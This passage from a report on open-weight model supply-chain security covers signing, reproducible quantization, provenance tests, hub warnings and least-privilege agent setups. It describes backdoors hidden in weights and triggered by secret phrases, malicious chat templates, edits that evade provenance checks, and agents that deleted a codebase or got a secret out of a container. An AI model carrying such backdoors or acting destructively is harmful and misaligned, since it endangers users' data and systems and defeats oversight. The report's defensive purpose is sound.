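Unit 42 recommends version pinning, which means requesting a specific version of a model instead of the latest. Hugging Face gives every saved version of a repository an identifier calculated from its contents. If an attacker takes over the repository's name, software that requests the old identifier should get an error rather than the attacker's files.

Pinning also prevents a publisher from replacing a file unnoticed, but it doesn't show that the chosen version is safe. A user who had pinned Mir2k's first upload would have avoided the malicious template but still downloaded the hidden Windows program. Because pinning keeps out corrections too, the user has to decide when to move to a newer version and check that version separately.

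### Why the chain breaks at quantized files

These checks work best when the user downloads exactly what the developer released. Most home users instead download a volunteer's quantized file, which can't match the developer's hash and isn't covered by the developer's signature.

The volunteer can sign the new file, but the signature proves only who made it. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest volunteer can sign a backdoored file just as validly as an honest one can sign a faithful conversion. Similarly, Fogel and colleagues note that nothing in the usual distribution process checks that a republished template matches the original.

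A publisher can name the base model that theirs was derived from in the repository's metadata. This is only the publisher's claim, and many don't provide it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face had a base model listed and 7.1% had a training dataset listed. Some of the models with no base model listed may not be derived from another model.

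The simplest remedy is for developers to publish and sign their own quantized files, so that users who choose them don't have to trust a volunteer. However, people want many sizes and formats. The volunteer account bartowski, for example, published 23 quantized versions of a single small Qwen model. Developers also can't do this for other people's fine-tuned or uncensored derivatives. Official files can also be defective, according to tests of 327 GGUF files cited by Liu and Tsai.

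### Repeating the conversion

An independent party could instead repeat the volunteer's conversion and compare the hashes. Liu and Tsai describe the quantized file as:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

The file a volunteer produces by converting a model depends on the full-precision weights, the recipe that sets how many bits each part of the model gets, and the calibration data, which is a file of statistics about which weights matter most. It also depends on other inputs, including the tokenizer and template, and on the computer and software used. If someone repeats the conversion with the same inputs and gets the same hash, the volunteer did not tamper with this step.

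Checking a file by rebuilding it and comparing the results is normal in some ordinary open-source software. Over 96% of packages in a release of the operating system Debian gave identical files when testers built them twice under different conditions. For models, Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026; the other two had no GGUF weight file. None of the 198 recorded enough information for this kind of check. All lacked a full record of the software build, which GGUF has no standard field for. For 148 repositories, a checker could get full-precision weights and any calibration data, although in some cases the weights were those of a parent model rather than the fine-tuned version.

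Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild some of bartowski's files anyway. The table shows their results for the Q4_K_M format on a computer with an x86 processor, the kind in most PCs. Each tensor is a matrix or other array of weights in the file.

| Model | Tensors in the file | Identical using only the published information | Identical after copying the recipe from the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 335 | 260 | 335 |
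| Qwen3.5-2B | 335 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 441 | 341 | 441 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 363 | 263 | 363 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 339 | 170 | Recipe already correct |

The published information was incomplete because "Q4_K_M" doesn't fully specify how a file was quantized. Bartowski had stored some tensors with more bits than the standard settings use. The Qwen2.5-7B file came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapts its calculations to the processor, and none of the six set-ups Liu and Tsai tried reproduced it. A failed match is therefore evidence of tampering only if the checker knows how the publisher made the file.

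Even with newer versions, rounding can cause a mismatch. Some processors multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round after each step. This difference can make the converter choose a different scale for a block of weights and store different numbers. In one test, turning off the combined operation made the converter's output identical on an Apple M4 and an x86 computer in all four formats. The change raised perplexity by 0.06%, within the margin of error, but it still wasn't llama.cpp's default in September 2026.

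The calibration statistics were harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recalculated them from the same text and model, but none of the 186 sets exactly matched the published ones. The differences were typically about 0.005%, yet using the new statistics changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized file. Publishers therefore need to share the calibration file itself if others are to reproduce the quantized file exactly.

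Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model sign a statement listing the inputs and set-up. Others would independently repeat the conversion and add their signed results to a public log, so home users could look up the result without a computer that can handle the full-precision model. Rebuilding only a sample would save work but could easily miss a small edit. If someone had altered one block out of a million, checking 10,000 random blocks would have a 1% chance of finding the altered one.

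A successful rebuild shows that the conversion was faithful to its inputs, but the inputs may be malicious. A rebuild would not detect the quantization attacks by Egashira and colleagues, because the volunteer in those attacks converts the model honestly. It also would not detect a backdoor already in the full-precision weights. Tracing the model back to the developer also requires checking the earlier conversion from the developer's files to a full-precision GGUF. Liu and Tsai reproduced that step exactly for the one model they tested.

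### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for details of AI models, such as the base model, training data and licence. If somebody discovered that a dataset was poisoned, good records would let users find every model trained on it.

Most current records would be little help. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an automatic tool to generate CycloneDX records for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The records averaged 54.3 out of 100 for completeness. Every model got full marks for the required fields, but these include items the tool can create itself, such as a serial number. Model-card information, such as limitations and training data, averaged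 19.5%. Only 38,542 records (39%) named a dataset, and only 211 had a meaningful description of the model.

The score also measures whether a field has an entry, not whether the entry is true. Signing a record would prevent other people from changing it later, which is the aim of CoSAI's industry proposal *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), but a publisher can still sign a false statement. Liu and Tsai found that none of the record formats they examined required publishers to list the calibration data as an input to quantization, so even an honest and complete record might not contain enough information to repeat the conversion.

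Records of training are harder still to verify, because repeating the training usually produces different weights. One alternative is attested training, in which protected hardware signs a statement about the program and data it used. Zingg and colleagues observe that this method only shifts trust to the hardware's manufacturer, and that researchers have shown it to be practical only for small models and fine-tuning.

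### Inferring a model's origin from the model itself

If a publisher provides no record, the weights may still show which model they came from. One simple test treats the corresponding matrices of two models as long lists of numbers, a and b, and calculates their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Two identical lists of weights have a similarity of 1. Models trained separately from different random weights should have a similarity close to 0, typically within 0.0005 for a matrix with 16.8 million weights. Quantization has little effect on this measure. In Liu and Tsai's tests, one 4-bit rounding step was typically about 0.27 standard deviations of the weights, which implies a similarity of roughly 0.997 between a quantized copy and its original. Ordinary fine-tuning also usually changes the weights only slightly, so this kind of test can reveal when a publisher presents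 somebody else's model as their own.

High similarity doesn't show that a model is unmodified. Tanveer's backdoored Phi-2 differed from the original in so few weights that its similarity would be almost exactly 1. People who want to hide a model's origin can reorder the neurons in a layer, along with their connections. The model's answers stay the same, but a simple comparison then pairs the wrong weights.

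Liu and Tsai tested whether a finer comparison could distinguish tampering from the harmless differences between two honest conversions. An honest conversion on a different set-up changed 0.22% of the weights in a 1.5-billion-weight model, mostly by tiny amounts. Their test detected every model in which they had randomly moved at least 0.2% of the weights by one rounding step, and it raised no false alarms on the six honest pairs of files. About two million such edits could still have gone unnoticed. They also made a targeted edit that evaded the test completely, slightly changing the numbers for one token so that the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

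Testers without access to the weights can compare models' answers, which is called model provenance testing. They give the same prompts to the suspect model, its supposed parent and several unrelated models, then count how often the suspect picks the same next token as each of the others. Suppose it agrees with the supposed parent on 700 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 550. The gap is about seven times its standard error, too large to be chance. However, models trained on similar data can also agree unusually often, and closely related models are hard to tell apart, as Gao and colleagues found when they applied their equality test to some Llama models.

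A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training a model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. This works like a harmless backdoor. If another model gives the same answer, it was probably derived from the developer's model. Later training may remove the fingerprint, so its absence doesn't rule out that origin. Someone who learns the secret could also train an unrelated model to give the same answer.

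Testing which model a set of weights descends from can also miss traits learned from another model's answers. CrowdStrike examined a smaller DeepSeek model whose weights would probably reveal its Llama ancestry, but not the trait it had apparently picked up from DeepSeek-R1's answers.

### Whether a signed model can still have a backdoor

A developer can sign a model that contains a backdoor, knowingly or not. Das (2026), a security researcher, made this point in a November talk at a conference of OWASP, a software security non-profit. Das's team had added 136 kilobytes of weights between two layers of Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a Cisco model that security teams use. The addition changed the model's behaviour only when a hidden phrase appeared. According to Das, the altered model passed a byte-for-byte hash comparison and every provenance check in current use.

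The altered model as a whole can't have the same hash as Cisco's whole release, because it contains extra data. The hashes may have matched because the comparison covered only the original weights, which an addition can leave unchanged, or because the expected hash came from the altered version. If Cisco had signed the whole folder and a user had checked for Cisco's signature, the check should have failed because of the added weights. If the attacker had signed the altered version instead, the signature would have been valid but not Cisco's.

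The demonstration is therefore a good argument against partial checks, and against accepting a valid signature without checking who signed. Das's broader objection still holds, because if Cisco had added the weights, or an attacker had added them before Cisco signed, the signature would have been valid and would have named Cisco. Das recommends scanning the weights as well as checking signatures. The scanner located the inserted layer in the team's own attack, but Das acknowledges that the method misses some attacks.

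Signing still reduces the number of people a user has to trust. Someone who downloads a volunteer's unsigned copy has to trust the developer, the volunteer and the hub not to have tampered with the model. If the developer signs its own quantized file and the user checks the signature, the user no longer has to trust the volunteer, and the hub can't swap the file unnoticed. The user still has to trust the developer and the signing system, but can choose a developer with a reputation to lose.

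A signature in a public log also makes it hard for a publisher to deny having released a file. This matters most when the signer is a known organisation. Mir2k could have signed with a throwaway email account, and investigators could have traced the signature only to that account. Even when the developer is known, blame may be hard to prove because, as Zingg and colleagues point out, a backdoor could have come from training data that somebody else had poisoned. The signature would still show who released the model, so users would know which of the developer's other models to treat with caution.

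## What distributors' warnings can and cannot do

Few home users check signatures or build records. They are more likely to see a warning, such as a sentence on the download page, a label in the model's name or a message before the model loads. Warnings differ in who controls them and in how much users can learn from them about changes to the model:

| Warning | Who controls it | What it can reveal about changes | Does it block anything? |
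|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Publisher | Whatever the publisher chooses to describe | No |
| Licence or use policy | Developer or publisher | Usually very little | No |
| "Uncensored" name or tag | Publisher | That somebody removed refusals | No |
| Access gate | Publisher | Whatever the publisher puts in the conditions | The download, until the user accepts |
| Scan result | Hub and security companies | Known kinds of malicious code | No |
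| Prompt about custom code | Maker of the loading software | That the model comes with its own program | Loading, until the user agrees |

### The warnings users see now

According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, model cards exist "to inform users of each model's limitations and biases", but their safety sections are often so general that they would fit almost any model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* gives the example "may generate harmful content", which doesn't tell a reader what testers tried or what went wrong. huihui-ai's warning about its abliterated Qwen model is similarly general, although the card does name the edit.

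Licences mostly concern what users may do with a model. The MIT and Apache licences, which covered 286 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, also disclaim any warranty. The Apache licence requires anyone who passes on a modified file to add a notice that they changed it, but they don't have to say what they changed. Only 106 of the 500 models had an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses.

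Words like "uncensored", "abliterated" and "heretic" in a model's name or tags are usually accurate, but they don't cover side effects or anything else the publisher did.

A publisher can also gate a model on Hugging Face, so that users have to log in and request access through a browser, according to the Dell Enterprise Hub's documentation. For gated datasets, users must also agree to share their username and email address with the author, according to Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*. A dishonest publisher who set up such a gate would get a list of potential victims. Publishers can also add a "not for all audiences" tag, which makes the site show a warning that visitors have to click through (ConductAtlas' *Not-For-All-Audiences Content Tagging*). The tag is voluntary, and it doesn't show whether anyone has changed the model.

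Scan results come from someone other than the publisher. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the site scans every file each time a publisher saves a change, and shows visitors a message if it finds an unsafe one. On nono31's *malicious-models-repo*, a repository filled with suspicious files, the message was "This model has 6 files scanned as unsafe." Since October 2025, the site has also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware, with a link to VirusTotal's full report.

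### What a warning has to achieve

A warning protects someone only if several things go right. The distributor has to know about the danger and be willing to state it. The warning then has to reach the user, who has to notice it, understand it and be able to act on it. As a rough formula:

P(protected) = P(known) × P(stated) × P(reaches user) × P(noticed) × P(understood) × P(acted on)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If each one is 80%, the warning protects about 26% of users. Nobody seems to have measured all of these probabilities for people who download models, but there is evidence about several steps.

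### Whether distributors know about a danger and disclose it

A malicious publisher knows about the danger and has reason to hide it. HiddenLayer found that the fake Privacy Filter's copied model card even included the link to OpenAI's real documentation. A careful reader who followed that link would have found accurate information about a different model.

Honest publishers often lack the information they would need to warn users. A volunteer who converts a model doesn't normally test it for side effects, and may not know how it was changed earlier. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* notes that developers rarely disclose in a standard way when they have trained a model on another model's answers, so people who get the model later can't tell where its behavior came from. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 50 people who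 publish models on Hugging Face, and the results suggest that time pressure and technical complexity contribute to incomplete documentation.

Hubs can warn users without the publisher's cooperation, but only about what their scans detect. Picklescan, one of Hugging Face's scanners, looks for functions listed as dangerous. ReversingLabs reports that researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, found unlisted functions that could run code, and that the scanner had trouble with damaged files. The scans also miss backdoors in the weights and altered chat templates like those Fogel and colleagues describe.

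The absence of a warning can also mislead users. Hugging Face explains that a file with no result may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. It says scanning can take up to a few minutes, but *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* reports that some scans of the fake model, which had no red label, were still in the queue after three days.

JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* tells customers that Hugging Face sometimes marks a model as dangerous when JFrog's own scanner doesn't, and vice versa. A security team can investigate the difference, but a person at home probably can't tell which result to trust.

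### How much documentation survives copying

Model cards have become more common, at least for popular models. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found no card for 60% of 55,280 models on Hugging Face. By January 2026, 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models had a card. These figures don't measure a trend, because the earlier sample included many obscure models.

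A model card may lack useful information. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,111 cards and found that publishers filled in the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often, and the section on training, which could record a modification, most consistently. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), based on a manual reading of 500 cards, reports that about 81% lacked all the details that belong in the section describing the model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that, in a sample of 100 cards, over 90% covered the model's architecture but only about 60% covered unsuitable uses.

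Much of what the original developer writes about a model is missing from the cards of its derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the cards of derivatives on Hugging Face with those of their parent models. A derivative's card was about 5,000 characters shorter on average, or roughly half the length of its parent's. About 30% of derivatives' cards contained a phrase such as "automatically generated", apparently because the fine-tuning software had written part of the card.

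A shorter card isn't necessarily worse, since a publisher can link to the original instead of repeating it. Licences are easier to compare, and in the same study they changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, mostly from restrictive to permissive. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on the agreement, yet publishers of Gemma derivatives who changed the licence most often chose Apache or MIT, which have none of Gemma's restrictions on use.

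More is lost when a developer builds a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) followed licences from dataset to model to application, and found that 37.5% of these chains dropped at least one category of licence terms. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found no README, the file that normally introduces a project, for 66.5% of 28,516 applications. Neither study tracked safety warnings. Warnings seem unlikely to do better, because publishers often have a legal duty to pass on licence terms but usually have no such duty for advice about a model's side effects.

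The model card is separate from the GGUF file that a runtime loads, so people who get the model through an application don't see a warning that is only on the download page.

### Whether users notice and understand warnings

People who choose models say that documentation matters to them. Ajibode and colleagues also surveyed 95 developers who use Hugging Face models in their software, and asked them to rate ten kinds of information. The table shows the share who called each one critical, compared with the publishers in the same survey:

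| Information | Developers who use models | Publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 40.3% | 51.2% |
| Documentation | 37.5% | 47.5% |
| Licence | 34.7% | 48.8% |
| Which base model it came from | 25.0% | 48.8% |
| Download or usage figures | 13.9% | 22.0% |
| Known organisation | 12.5% | 9.8% |
| Likes and other signs of popularity | 8.3% | 2.4% |

Only a quarter of these developers considered the base model critical, although users can't compare a derivative with its base model unless they know which model that is. About 31% said they trace a model's history beyond its immediate parent.

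These answers may overstate how carefully people choose. Only about 5% of the developers invited took part, and people who answer a survey about documentation may care about it more than most. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) cites a claim from earlier interviews that popularity affects the choice of a model more than its quality or maintenance does. The survey also didn't cover people who only chat with a model at home, and none of its ten items was a warning or a scan result.

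Popularity is a poor guide to how well a publisher has documented a model's risks. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that, among 66,909 models, the most popular tenth had longer cards with more code examples and links than the least popular 80%. But *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* found that, among the 500 most-downloaded models, download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how often the cards used words related to safety and governance. The company that made the model was a better guide, with Meta's and Google's cards containing more of these words than Qwen's, though counting words doesn't show whether the information is useful.

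False alarms may lead users to ignore real warnings. According to The Next Web (2026), the security company Protect AI has scanned more than four million models for Hugging Face and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. Even if 500 of the flagged models were malicious, far more than the known cases, fewer than one in a hundred would be a real threat. Hugging Face acknowledges on its *Third-party scanner* page that code inside a weights file "is not always malicious".

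A user who has dismissed several such messages without harm has little reason to take the next one seriously. Psychologists call this habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. Researchers have studied it with web browser security warnings, but there seems to be no comparable experiment with people downloading models. The browser results may not apply to model downloads, because a browser can put its warning in front of the page the user is trying to open, while a scan result appears on a page the user may never visit.

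Even people who notice a warning may not understand it. On nono31's repository, the explanation beside one unsafe file was "Detected Pickle imports (1)", followed by the name of a system function. A Python programmer could work out that the file might run a command, but most other people would learn only that something was wrong, and might wonder whether it affected the file they wanted.

### Whether users can act on a warning

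The most useful warnings include steps users can take. HiddenLayer told anyone who had run the fake Privacy Filter on Windows to treat the computer as fully compromised, preferably wipe it, and then change every stored password from a clean device. But someone who reads that a model may generate harmful content can only decide whether to use it, and the same warning probably applies to the alternatives.

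HiddenLayer published its advice partly for people who had downloaded the files before Hugging Face removed them. Once the page was gone, those people would have had to find out somewhere else.

Declining a warning prompt doesn't always protect the user. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes a problem in how Hugging Face's software handled models with custom code for generating text. The software saved the publisher's Python files to the user's disk even if the user declined the prompt asking whether to trust them. If the software later reused the same folder while loading a trusted model, it could run malicious code from those files. CERT/CC knew of no fix when it wrote its notice, and advised users to check or clear the folder from time to time.

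### How hubs apply their rules

A hub can also remove a model instead of warning people about it. Hugging Face's content policy bans malicious code, schemes to manipulate likes, and content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* shows that Hugging Face can remove or disable content and suspend accounts.

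Enforcement depends partly on users. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that anyone can report a repository by choosing a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" or "other") and describing the problem. The report opens a public discussion, which might warn other visitors. But there is no specific option for undisclosed changes to a model, and users won't report changes they can't detect.

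The rules are harder to apply to models whose publishers openly removed the safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI news site Transformer, that in July Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic. In early October, it took down a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its publisher, Audnai, had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from Audnai stayed up behind an access gate, as did several models that other publishers advertised for cyberattacks. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it removed one and not the others.

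This inconsistency reflects a real difficulty. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals simply "turns a model into an answering machine". On that view, an abliterated model isn't designed for attacks, even if an attacker would find it useful. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but worried about making the modified models so widely available.

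This dispute is mainly about harm to other people, but strict enforcement could also make it harder for users to know what they are running. If a hub removes models because of words like "offensive" or "uncensored", publishers can keep the same weights and drop the words. Users would then lose one of the few reliable labels for a change to the weights. There is no clear evidence that this has happened, and the other models advertised for attacks show that such words don't always lead to removal.

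Removing a model from one hub does not keep it out of circulation. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users copied image models to Hugging Face after another site, Civitai, announced that it would ban them. In July 2026 the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter asking Hugging Face what review it had carried out before making third-party image-editing tools public. These cases concern sexual images, but the same problem applies to altered language models, because a hub that accepts uploads from anyone will often discover what it is hosting only after people have downloaded it.

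### The case for warnings

Despite these weaknesses, warnings are useful and take little effort. A publisher who has removed a model's refusals can say so in one line, which helps people who want such a model find it and helps a parent or a small business avoid it. These labels also made it possible to count the 6,500 models in July without testing any of them.

There is also some evidence that people respond to model cards. *What's documented in AI?* describes adding detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and reports a moderate association with higher weekly downloads. The result gives honest publishers a reason to write better cards, but it doesn't show that readers become more careful. A malicious publisher can also attract downloads with a detailed card.

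The strongest warnings block a risky action unless the user chooses to allow it, so they protect even users who don't read them. PyTorch now does this with many malicious pickles, and Transformers does it with a model's own Python files. Suppose 1,000 people try to load a malicious model. A message on the download page would protect 100 of them if 10% heeded it, while a block would protect 900 if 10% overrode it.

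Blocking works best against dangers that software can recognise reliably, such as a file that tries to run a command. If a hub blocked all 51,700 models that Protect AI flagged, many users would probably find a harmless model blocked and learn to override the block. Blocking every model with changed weights would be worse, because it would stop nearly all the quantized files that people run at home.

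## Who should do what to protect users

Blocking a harmful model works only if software can recognise the danger. Where it can't, users need better evidence of where a model came from, and they need to know why that evidence matters. The argument for providing it has four premises:

1. People can hide harmful changes in a model.
2. Individual users cannot reliably find those changes.
3. Distributors' warnings do not fill the gap.
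4. Records of origin reduce the number of parties a user has to trust.

The conclusion is that developers, publishers and hubs should keep such records and show them to users. Critics can dispute any of the four premises, or accept them all and still object that keeping records takes work.

### Few known attacks

Researchers have demonstrated many hidden changes to weights, so the first premise is hard to deny. A sceptic can accept it and still point out that criminals seem to make little use of such changes. Düzgün's scan found five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories, and the known attacks on users relied on code, templates and scripts rather than backdoors in the weights.

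The sceptic is largely right that checking a model's origin isn't worth an individual user's time. Suppose the check takes two minutes, which a user values at 67 cents, and running a malicious model would cost that user $2,000. The check is worthwhile only if at least one in 3,000 of the models they download is malicious. At Düzgün's rate for GGUF repositories, about one in 45,000, the expected loss per download is four cents.

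The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion for a hub, because a hub can check once for everyone. Reading the 3,130 distinct chat templates that Fogel and colleagues counted would take one person about 13 working weeks at ten minutes per template.

The known rate is also a poor guide to backdoors in weights, because nobody can reliably find them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI policy in general. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Adopting signed releases early carries little risk, because signing takes little effort and does no harm if the attacks never come. Making backdoor scans compulsory early would be much riskier, because most alarms from current detectors would probably be false.

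Records of a model's origin are useful even without an attack. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a flaw in a popular base model can spread to many applications, and that a fix reaches only those whose developers choose to adopt it. With records of which models were built from the flawed one, a hub could put a notice on every affected model's page.

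### The comparison with closed models

People who use a closed model through a website can't inspect its weights, and the company can change the model without telling them. Demanding more of open models may therefore seem unfair, since outsiders can at least examine them. Tse and colleagues write that this access lets researchers look for bugs, biases and differences between a developer's claims and a model's behaviour, and test attacks with the same tools a real attacker would use. CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 depended on this access.

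Closed models have a different advantage because one company usually trains and runs the model and can correct it for everyone at once. Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The testers didn't need the weights to find these problems, but they would have had difficulty finding a well-hidden backdoor without them.

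The comparison shows that open weights have real benefits, but a home user benefits from outside scrutiny only if their copy matches the one outsiders examined. An audit of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini is weak evidence about a copy converted by a stranger unless something, such as records of origin, connects the two files.

Outsiders also examine only a small share of models, and most models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads. Tse and colleagues caution that scrutiny helps only if people have the skills and coordination to act on what they find. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

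### Better warnings and misleading badges

Warnings would work better if they were less vague and better placed, and someone could dispute the third premise by arguing that this is all hubs need to fix. But a distributor can't warn people about a change it doesn't know about. With records, hubs could write specific warnings, such as "this chat template differs from Microsoft's".

The fourth premise can be put in terms of probability. Let d, v and h be the chances that the developer, the volunteer who converted the model and the hub have tampered with it. If these are independent:

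P(somebody tampered) = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − v)(1 − h)

Suppose d and h are each 0.01% and v is 0.5%, for a total of about 0.52%. If the developer signs its own quantized file and the user checks the signature, the user relies only on the developer and the signing system. If the signing system's risk is also 0.01%, the total falls to 0.02%. In this invented example, nearly all of the benefit comes from no longer relying on the least trustworthy party. If the volunteer were as reliable as the developer, the total would fall only from 0.03% to 0.02%.

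People may mistake a "verified" badge for a promise that the model is safe. Suppose a badge reduces the chance of tampering by 80%, but users then give the model access to things worth ten times as much. Their expected loss doubles, because 0.2 × 10 = 2. Badges can also be wrong, as Unit 42 showed with a model that Vertex AI listed as verified.

The best reply is to make the badge more specific, such as "Microsoft published this file." A hub can check that claim, and the wording doesn't imply that anyone has tested the model for backdoors. Users also shouldn't rely on the badge when deciding what a model may access, since a genuine model can still make serious mistakes.

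### The burden on volunteers

Volunteers make most quantized models. If they had to sign files, document every step and answer legal questions, some would stop, and users would depend more on large companies.

Hubs and software makers could do much of this work automatically. A hub could sign each upload, as Kaggle did in its experiment, and conversion software could record its version, its settings and a hash of the calibration data in each file. Hugging Face could require manual work only for the 1.5% of its repositories that receive nearly all downloads.

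Volunteers can sign their files without revealing their legal names. Someone who publishes under the same pseudonym for years can sign every file with the same key, so users can check that a new file comes from the same person.

Part of the objection still stands. If records work, many people will choose Microsoft's signed file over a newcomer's, even when the newcomer is honest. Runtimes would make this much worse if they refused to run anything from an unverified publisher. Labeling such models would harm small publishers less, and users would still know that the publisher was unverified.

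### What each party can do

| Party | Measures | Example of a problem they address | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sign releases and publish quantized versions | A volunteer alters the model during conversion | A flaw in the developer's own weights |
| Volunteer publisher | Record the inputs, settings and software used | Nobody can repeat the conversion to check it | A faithful conversion of a malicious model |
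| Hub | Verify accounts, retire old names, scan templates, show lineage | Mir2k replaces two templates after publication | A backdoor in the weights |
| Runtime | Display templates and refuse unsigned changes | An attacker takes over an account and replaces a file | A change signed by a dishonest publisher |
| User | Choose known publishers, pin versions, limit access | An agent sends passwords to an attacker | Wrong or biased answers |

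Developers could give many home users an alternative to a volunteer's copy by publishing three or four common sizes, rather than every format. They should also put the official template and file hashes on their own websites, so that an attacker who takes over their hub account can't change those copies too. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance techniques in technical reports for ten of the most-downloaded model families released in 2025, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, though some developers may have used them without reporting it.

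Hubs could check a model's lineage instead of relying on what its publisher claims. Mapping a whole hub with current methods would take millions of comparisons between models, according to Casper and colleagues. Comparing each new upload only with its stated parent would take far fewer. This would reveal many false claims, but merged models are harder to check because they have several parents.

Tse and colleagues suggest that distribution platforms run "know-your-customer" checks, which would help them trace misuse. To protect users, a platform mainly needs to know who uploads models. Checking the identity of everyone who downloads them would reduce the privacy that people want from local models and provide no information about the files.

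A runtime could remember which key signed a model when the user first installed it, then refuse any replacement not signed with the same key. This would work for volunteers as well as companies. It wouldn't stop a publisher like Mir2k, who could sign a malicious update. For that case, the runtime could show which lines of the template had changed.

### One model, three uses

Suppose the owner of a small shop downloads a volunteer's 4-bit copy of Phi-3.5-mini. The precautions worth taking depend on what they use it for:

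expected loss = P(harmful output or action) × damage it could do

Evidence of origin can reduce the probability, while limits on access reduce the damage.

**Offline chat.** The owner first uses the model to draft letters and answer everyday questions, with the computer offline and no tools connected, so a hidden change can affect only the text. The worst likely outcomes are that the owner believes bad advice or runs a command that the model suggests, as Mir2k's templates were designed to make people do. The owner probably needs only to choose an established publisher, keep the same file and never run a command that the model offers unprompted. Advice about health, law or money needs a second source even if the model is unaltered.

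The owner then asks for code for the shop's website. A security flaw in it could harm customers long after the conversation, and the owner may never notice. It now makes sense to look for a quantized version from Microsoft itself, or at least to pin the volunteer's version and note its hash. If somebody later finds a problem with that version, the owner will know which code to check.

Unaltered models write insecure code too, so the site's owner should check the code a model writes even when they know where the model came from. They should run a security scanner, try the code on a copy of the site without real customer data, and ask a programmer to read the parts that handle passwords and payments.

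**An agent with files and network access.** Finally, the owner connects the model to an agent that reads invoices and enters them in an online accounting service. A hidden change to the weights could now cause the agent to steal passwords, alter payments or delete files within seconds.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), includes a companion report on agents. Its first principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task. The companion report cites Anthropic's argument that isolation has to cover both files and the network, because a compromised agent can use either to escape limits on the other. It also describes OpenAI's Codex, which by default has no network access and can edit files only in its current workspace.

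The shop owner could apply the same principle as follows:

- Run the agent's tools in an isolated environment, under an account without administrator rights.
- Give the agent copies of the invoices in one folder and let it write only to another.
- Block all network connections except to the accounting service.
- Create a login for that service that can draft entries but can't make payments.
- Keep passwords and private documents out of the environment completely.
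- Store a log of every command where the agent can't change it.
- Start with fake invoices, and approve anything irreversible by hand.

No single measure on this list is enough. JFrog's backdoored model got a secret out of a container, so secrets should be kept outside it. Manual approval also becomes less reliable as people get used to clicking "yes".

These limits help whatever causes the harmful action, including a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice, and even when nobody has acted maliciously. The Singapore Consensus mentions an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025.

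Few shop owners will set all this up themselves. The companion report assigns separate duties to the agent's developer, the organisation that deploys it and the cloud platform, but someone running an agent at home is effectively both deployer and platform. The report also recommends that whoever controls the product should enforce isolation. For most home users, that would be the maker of the agent program, who could switch off file and network access by default and let users add permissions one at a time.

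### Three sets of expert recommendations

The three main documents with recommendations on open-weight models focus more on people who use models to harm others than on harm to the person running the model. This affects their recommendations on provenance.

Casper and colleagues set out 16 open research problems. They want tools that can identify a model and the changes people have made since its release, mainly so that researchers and developers can study how models spread. They acknowledge that cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model currently takes far too much computation for large models, and that a watermark, a hidden identifying mark in a model, can become undetectable after quantization, fine-tuning, merging or pruning. Home users' models have often been through at least one of these changes.

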